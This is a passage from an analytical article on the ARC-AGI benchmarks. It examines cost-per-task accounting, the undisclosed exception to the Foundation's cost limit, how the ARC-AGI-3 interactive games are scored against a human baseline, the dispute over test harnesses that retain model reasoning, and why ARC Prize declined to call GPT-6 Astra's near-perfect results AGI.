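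The changes could determine whether a result was valid. The Foundation accepted the 75.7% score because the run cost less than its $10,000 limit. In their 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues estimated the cost of the same setting at $200 a puzzle. At that price, 100 puzzles would have cost $20,000 and exceeded the limit, even though the model and its answers were the same.

Better methods also make old costs out of date. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half and scoring 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. In 2024, an entry by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public tasks, on a leaderboard that allowed up to $10,000 per run. A cost per task therefore needs a date, and reporting the amount of computing would also help because it doesn't change with the price.

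It is also unclear how to measure the human cost. The Foundation paid the people who tested ARC-AGI-3 about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. In its September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize estimated that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents per game if bought as electricity. The payment is about 19,000 times the energy cost. The payment is the better comparison for an employer deciding whether to use AI, while the energy is closer to what a biologist would mean by efficiency.

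Training is a bigger omission from cost per task, which measures only how cheaply a system uses a skill it already has. The Foundation's policy doesn't limit what developers may spend on training before the test, although Chollet's definition of intelligence would take training into account. A company could spend a billion dollars training a model to solve grid puzzles, then run it for a cent a puzzle and look extremely efficient.

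### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that the Foundation introduced the limit for outside entries. It would reimburse up to $2,500 of the cost of a new high score, which gave entrants a reason to keep costs down. In March 2026 Knoop described the limit as a general safeguard for official test runs. In late November the testing policy still capped the cost of any run on the semi-private set at $2,500.

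But in September the Foundation had published twelve semi-private runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 that cost from $17,332 to $49,791, all above the limit. Knoop was among the early reviewers of the post, which doesn't mention the limit or explain the exception.

Enforcing the $10,000 limit would have excluded one of the year's most important results, so there was a good reason to make an exception. But not disclosing the exception was a mistake, because outside entrants still have to keep to the limit and can't tell when it applies.

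The runs also cast doubt on the idea that a high cost indicates brute force. With the standard setup, the cheapest run had the highest score, and the most expensive one scored little more than half as much. Presumably a model that works out a game's rules early can finish it in fewer moves and therefore with less computing. Publishing every run with its cost would serve Knoop's purpose better than a fixed limit, since readers could see when a developer had paid heavily for a few extra points.

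### Did the efficiency gap need new ideas?

In December 2025, Knoop split the rest of the grid-puzzle challenge into two problems. He said that closing the accuracy gap, the distance to 85%, was now mostly engineering, while closing the efficiency gap still needed science and new ideas. This fit the results at the time, when AI could score 54% for about $30 a task but only 24% for 20 cents.

A year later, contest entries had closed the accuracy gap at low cost. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* barred internet access during the test and required winners to publish their code, so these scores can't have come from a large commercial model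 accessed remotely.

The teams had little computing power. In July 2026 the leaderboard listed a limit of $50 per contest entry for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, an account by the 2025 entrant Trelis, gives that year's limit as 12 hours on four L4s, modest data-centre chips. If Chen's system used the whole $50, it cost about 46 cents per solved task. NVARC's system cost 83 cents per solved task and scored much lower.

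It isn't clear that this took the new ideas Knoop expected. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules or programs, and test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle. Neither was new, since winning entries had used forms of test-time adaptation in 2024 and 2025, and program search goes back to the 2020 contest. Combining such methods helped. Case and Danger joined their symbolic program to NVARC's neural one and reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. A combination can also be a new idea, but judging by cost per task, the efficiency gap seems to have been more of an engineering problem than Knoop thought.

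He may still be right about efficiency in Chollet's sense. The contest limited how much computing teams used during the test, but not how many practice puzzles they trained on beforehand. Systems that learned from very little data did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, a tiny network that trains only on the puzzle it is given, scored about 4%, and Vakde's network scored 7%. The most promising result is the 35.69% that a model with 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored on the public leaderboard in 2026. It was trained from scratch, meaning that its makers didn't start from an existing model, but they could still have trained it on any number of artificial puzzles.

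In the San Diego study, ordinary people solved 66% of the puzzles without such preparation. To find out whether AI can match that, researchers would have to limit, or at least measure, the practice a system gets before the test and the computing it uses during the test.

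## Interactive tests and ARC-AGI-3

Someone solving a grid puzzle has all the information from the start and knows the goal is to fill in the missing grid. Keeping puzzles secret beforehand and reporting the cost of solving them don't change this. A high score therefore can't show whether a system would look for information, work out an unstated goal, or change a long plan when something went wrong. Kamradt told Scientific American that nearly all benchmarks were "stateless", meaning they consist of a single question and a single answer, and that few everyday decisions are like that.

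According to TBPN Digest, Knoop splits the problem of building AI agents into carrying out a known strategy and discovering one. To carry out a strategy, an agent takes in its situation, picks the next step and executes it. To discover one, it has to explore, learn how things work, settle on a goal and form a plan. A driver with a list of addresses only has to carry out a strategy, while a newcomer to a job that nobody has explained has to discover one. In March 2026, Knoop thought recent models had got better at carrying out strategies but were still poor at discovering them, even in Pokémon games, which people have written a great deal about.

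Knoop thought a new test made of games was still worthwhile because researchers had done much of the discovering themselves in AI's famous wins at Go, Dota and Mario from 2016 to 2019. They built search procedures, feedback signals and other aids by hand for each game. AlphaZero found its own strategy for Go, but even then its designers had supplied the rules and a definition of winning. Kamradt made a similar complaint about Claude's attempts at Pokémon in a 2025 conference talk. He said the model had got stuck in one place for three days and needed people to intervene, although its training data was full of Pokémon material.

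### A game without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. In its standard prompt, the Foundation tells an AI model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not how the game works or what winning involves.

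In the game ls20, also known as Locksmith, a player might go through these steps:

1. They press a key and a small block moves. After a few more presses they know which key moves it in which direction, and that walls stop it.
2. They steer the block over an odd-looking spot on the map, and a symbol elsewhere on the screen changes.
3. They notice a similar symbol at another place on the map and guess that the two have to match.
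4. They go back over the odd spot until the symbols match, then take the block to the other symbol. The level ends, so the guess was right.
5. The next level adds something new, and they have to explore again.

*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games test, and Locksmith involves all of them. Trying the keys is exploration, learning what the odd spot does is modelling, deciding that the symbols should match is goal-setting, and working out a route is planning. When Knoop launched the preview in July 2025, a person played Locksmith live and finished several levels in under five minutes, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches V3 interactive benchmark and $10K agent contest* (2025).

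### What random search could beat

The preview had three public games and a month-long contest, which ARC Prize judged on three hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that most people beat the public games, and that the winning program, StochasticGoose from the company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%. The program was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and otherwise acted more or less at random. In vc33, a game in which the player shifts volume between objects until they reach set heights, it clicked nearly 350 times to no effect before it learned which squares responded. People finish the first level of that game in fewer than five moves.

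StochasticGoose completed 18 levels in the contest using 255,964 actions, more than 14,000 per level. It beat every entry built around a language model, though few people would say it had learned the games. The Foundation concluded that some of its games were too easy to beat by random search.

The ARC Prize Foundation made the full benchmark much harder to beat by random play. Its engineers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, and rejected games in which the programs beat any level after the first. They allowed random play to succeed more often on opening levels, which serve as tutorials. A random player beats the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts, whereas the limit for ordinary levels was once in 10,000.

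### The human baseline and the hidden games

The Foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and half of all attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. The finished benchmark has 135 games, each of which at least two people had completed.

The Foundation sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves taken by the people who finished it. If an even number of people finished, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so it describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

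Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The hidden games are harder for both people and AI, and they mostly use different mechanics. To keep the games distinct, the designers compared the programs needed to solve them. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

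The Foundation never counts scores on the public games as progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

### How the score works

A system's score on a level depends on how many moves it needed compared with the human baseline:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If people finish a level in 20 moves and an AI takes 40, the AI scores (20 ÷ 40)², or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the designers thought too generous. An AI that needs fewer moves than people can score slightly over 100% on a level, but a cap prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for levels it never finished.

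Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth and add up to 15. Suppose an AI matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. The overall score is the average across games.

The rule makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would score nearly 7%. If it took three times as many moves, it would score 0.7%, about the same as a model that could hardly play. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by Qiksolve, Chollet defended the rule as a way to discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels.

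Another commenter in that discussion doubted that a test could be a test for AGI if the average person would score below 50% on it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimated from the Foundation's game logs that the average human tester did score below that, at 48%. The Foundation's human score of 100% is that of a hypothetical player who finishes every level at the baseline. The average is lower mainly, it seems, because many people don't finish. Someone who gets stuck on the fourth of five levels can't score more than 40%, however well they played the first three.

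### From under 1% to 100%

At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Kamradt said one reason was that models would decide they were playing a familiar game, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and couldn't abandon that idea. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation later studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%.

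Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that if the trend continued, AI would saturate the test by the end of the year. With a different harness, AI saturated it in about two months. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its moves. The table gives scores on the hidden games, and the latest scores come from Faisal's report of the Foundation's December results.

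| Model | When | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Contest teams' scores on the fully private games also improved. Tufa Labs, whose near-random search had won the preview with 12.58%, won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. That score left the $700,000 grand prize unclaimed.

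Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, had told Push to Talk that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate it, and that a big lab wouldn't do so with money and computing power. He stressed that this was his personal view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. That doesn't sound like a new paradigm, though the description is vague enough that it could include one.

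### The harness dispute

OpenAI argued in its July post that the Foundation's harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had only a record of its moves and the short notes in its replies.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, the record could hold only about 42 pictures. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of vc33 alone, so by the end of a level that long, a model no longer had a record of how the level began.

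Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. They kept the private reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of dropping it, a method OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The new settings were already standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The Foundation had good reason to use a bare harness, because developers can put a lot of their own intelligence into the software around a model, and the score then partly measures theirs. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested those harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models in *Frontier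 Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, though they reran games that had gone badly with the stronger model and kept the better score. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan.

These harnesses supply a method for playing unfamiliar games, whereas OpenAI's settings supply only memory. Kamradt's rule also favours OpenAI. He told Push to Talk that the Foundation won't credit help that someone adds in front of the API, the interface through which customers use a model, but accepts whatever a company puts behind it for general use. Retained reasoning and compaction are features of that kind.

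In September the Foundation decided to report results from both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize explained that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. It said a future AGI ought to manage under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it.

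In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers asked for. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no reasoning effort. If the model did no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had little reasoning to keep, and compaction must have accounted for much of the gain.

The results don't support the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3%, even though the games were easier. Astra also scored about eight times as high as Sol in the standard harness. The adapter mattered a great deal, but only because the model could use it.

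Knoop asks whether a machine can learn something new as efficiently as a person, and the adapter result is the better evidence on that question. The human testers could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, which nobody would count as outside help. A test that takes this memory away from the AI compares a person with something closer to an amnesiac. Even so, Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness was probably above the average tester's score, which OpenAI estimated at 48% on the easier games.

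The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, but it isn't neutral. OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, so removing it may hurt them more than it hurts a rival's. Without retained reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra lost about 30 points and Gemini 4 Argon nearly 48. Some of Claude Fable 5.2's lead in that column may come from being better at writing notes to itself, a useful skill but not the one the games were meant to test. The standard harness's main advantage is that the Foundation can read everything a model carries from one move to the next, whereas with the adapter it can't see the reasoning the model keeps.

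### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, the Foundation expected AI to remain less action-efficient than people, and probably to need far more exploration even when it finished a game. This was a reasonable guess after StochasticGoose, but it was wrong. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people.

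Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The Foundation treats those results as the work of the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

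Comparing moves favors AI somewhat more than it appears to. Only moves count, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for finishing it, however many moves they took. A person can often press a key and see what happens more quickly than they can work it out, and the players had little reason not to do that. But the models weren't told that moves counted either, and differences in incentive are unlikely to come close to explaining how a model could beat the typical successful player on nearly every level.

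A larger reservation is that action efficiency, like cost per task, leaves out training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many games Astra played beforehand. The score also leaves out the years of experience people bring to a new game.

### Why the Foundation didn't call it AGI

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone and a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a designed solution. Real work often has none of these features.

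The Foundation had taken this position while every model still scored below 1%, when Donkers told Push to Talk that saturating the test wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, although failing it was good evidence that it hadn't. But by the paper's standard, an AI beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency on games it has never seen, and Astra did so on the semi-private games.

Knoop's part in this verdict is unclear. The September post names him and Chollet as early reviewers, so he presumably had no serious objection, but it was written on the Foundation's behalf and contains no quotes from either of them. His clearest statement on the subject dates from March, before any model had done well. He repeated that the field could declare AGI when ARC had no gaps left to test, and said that work on the next version had already begun.
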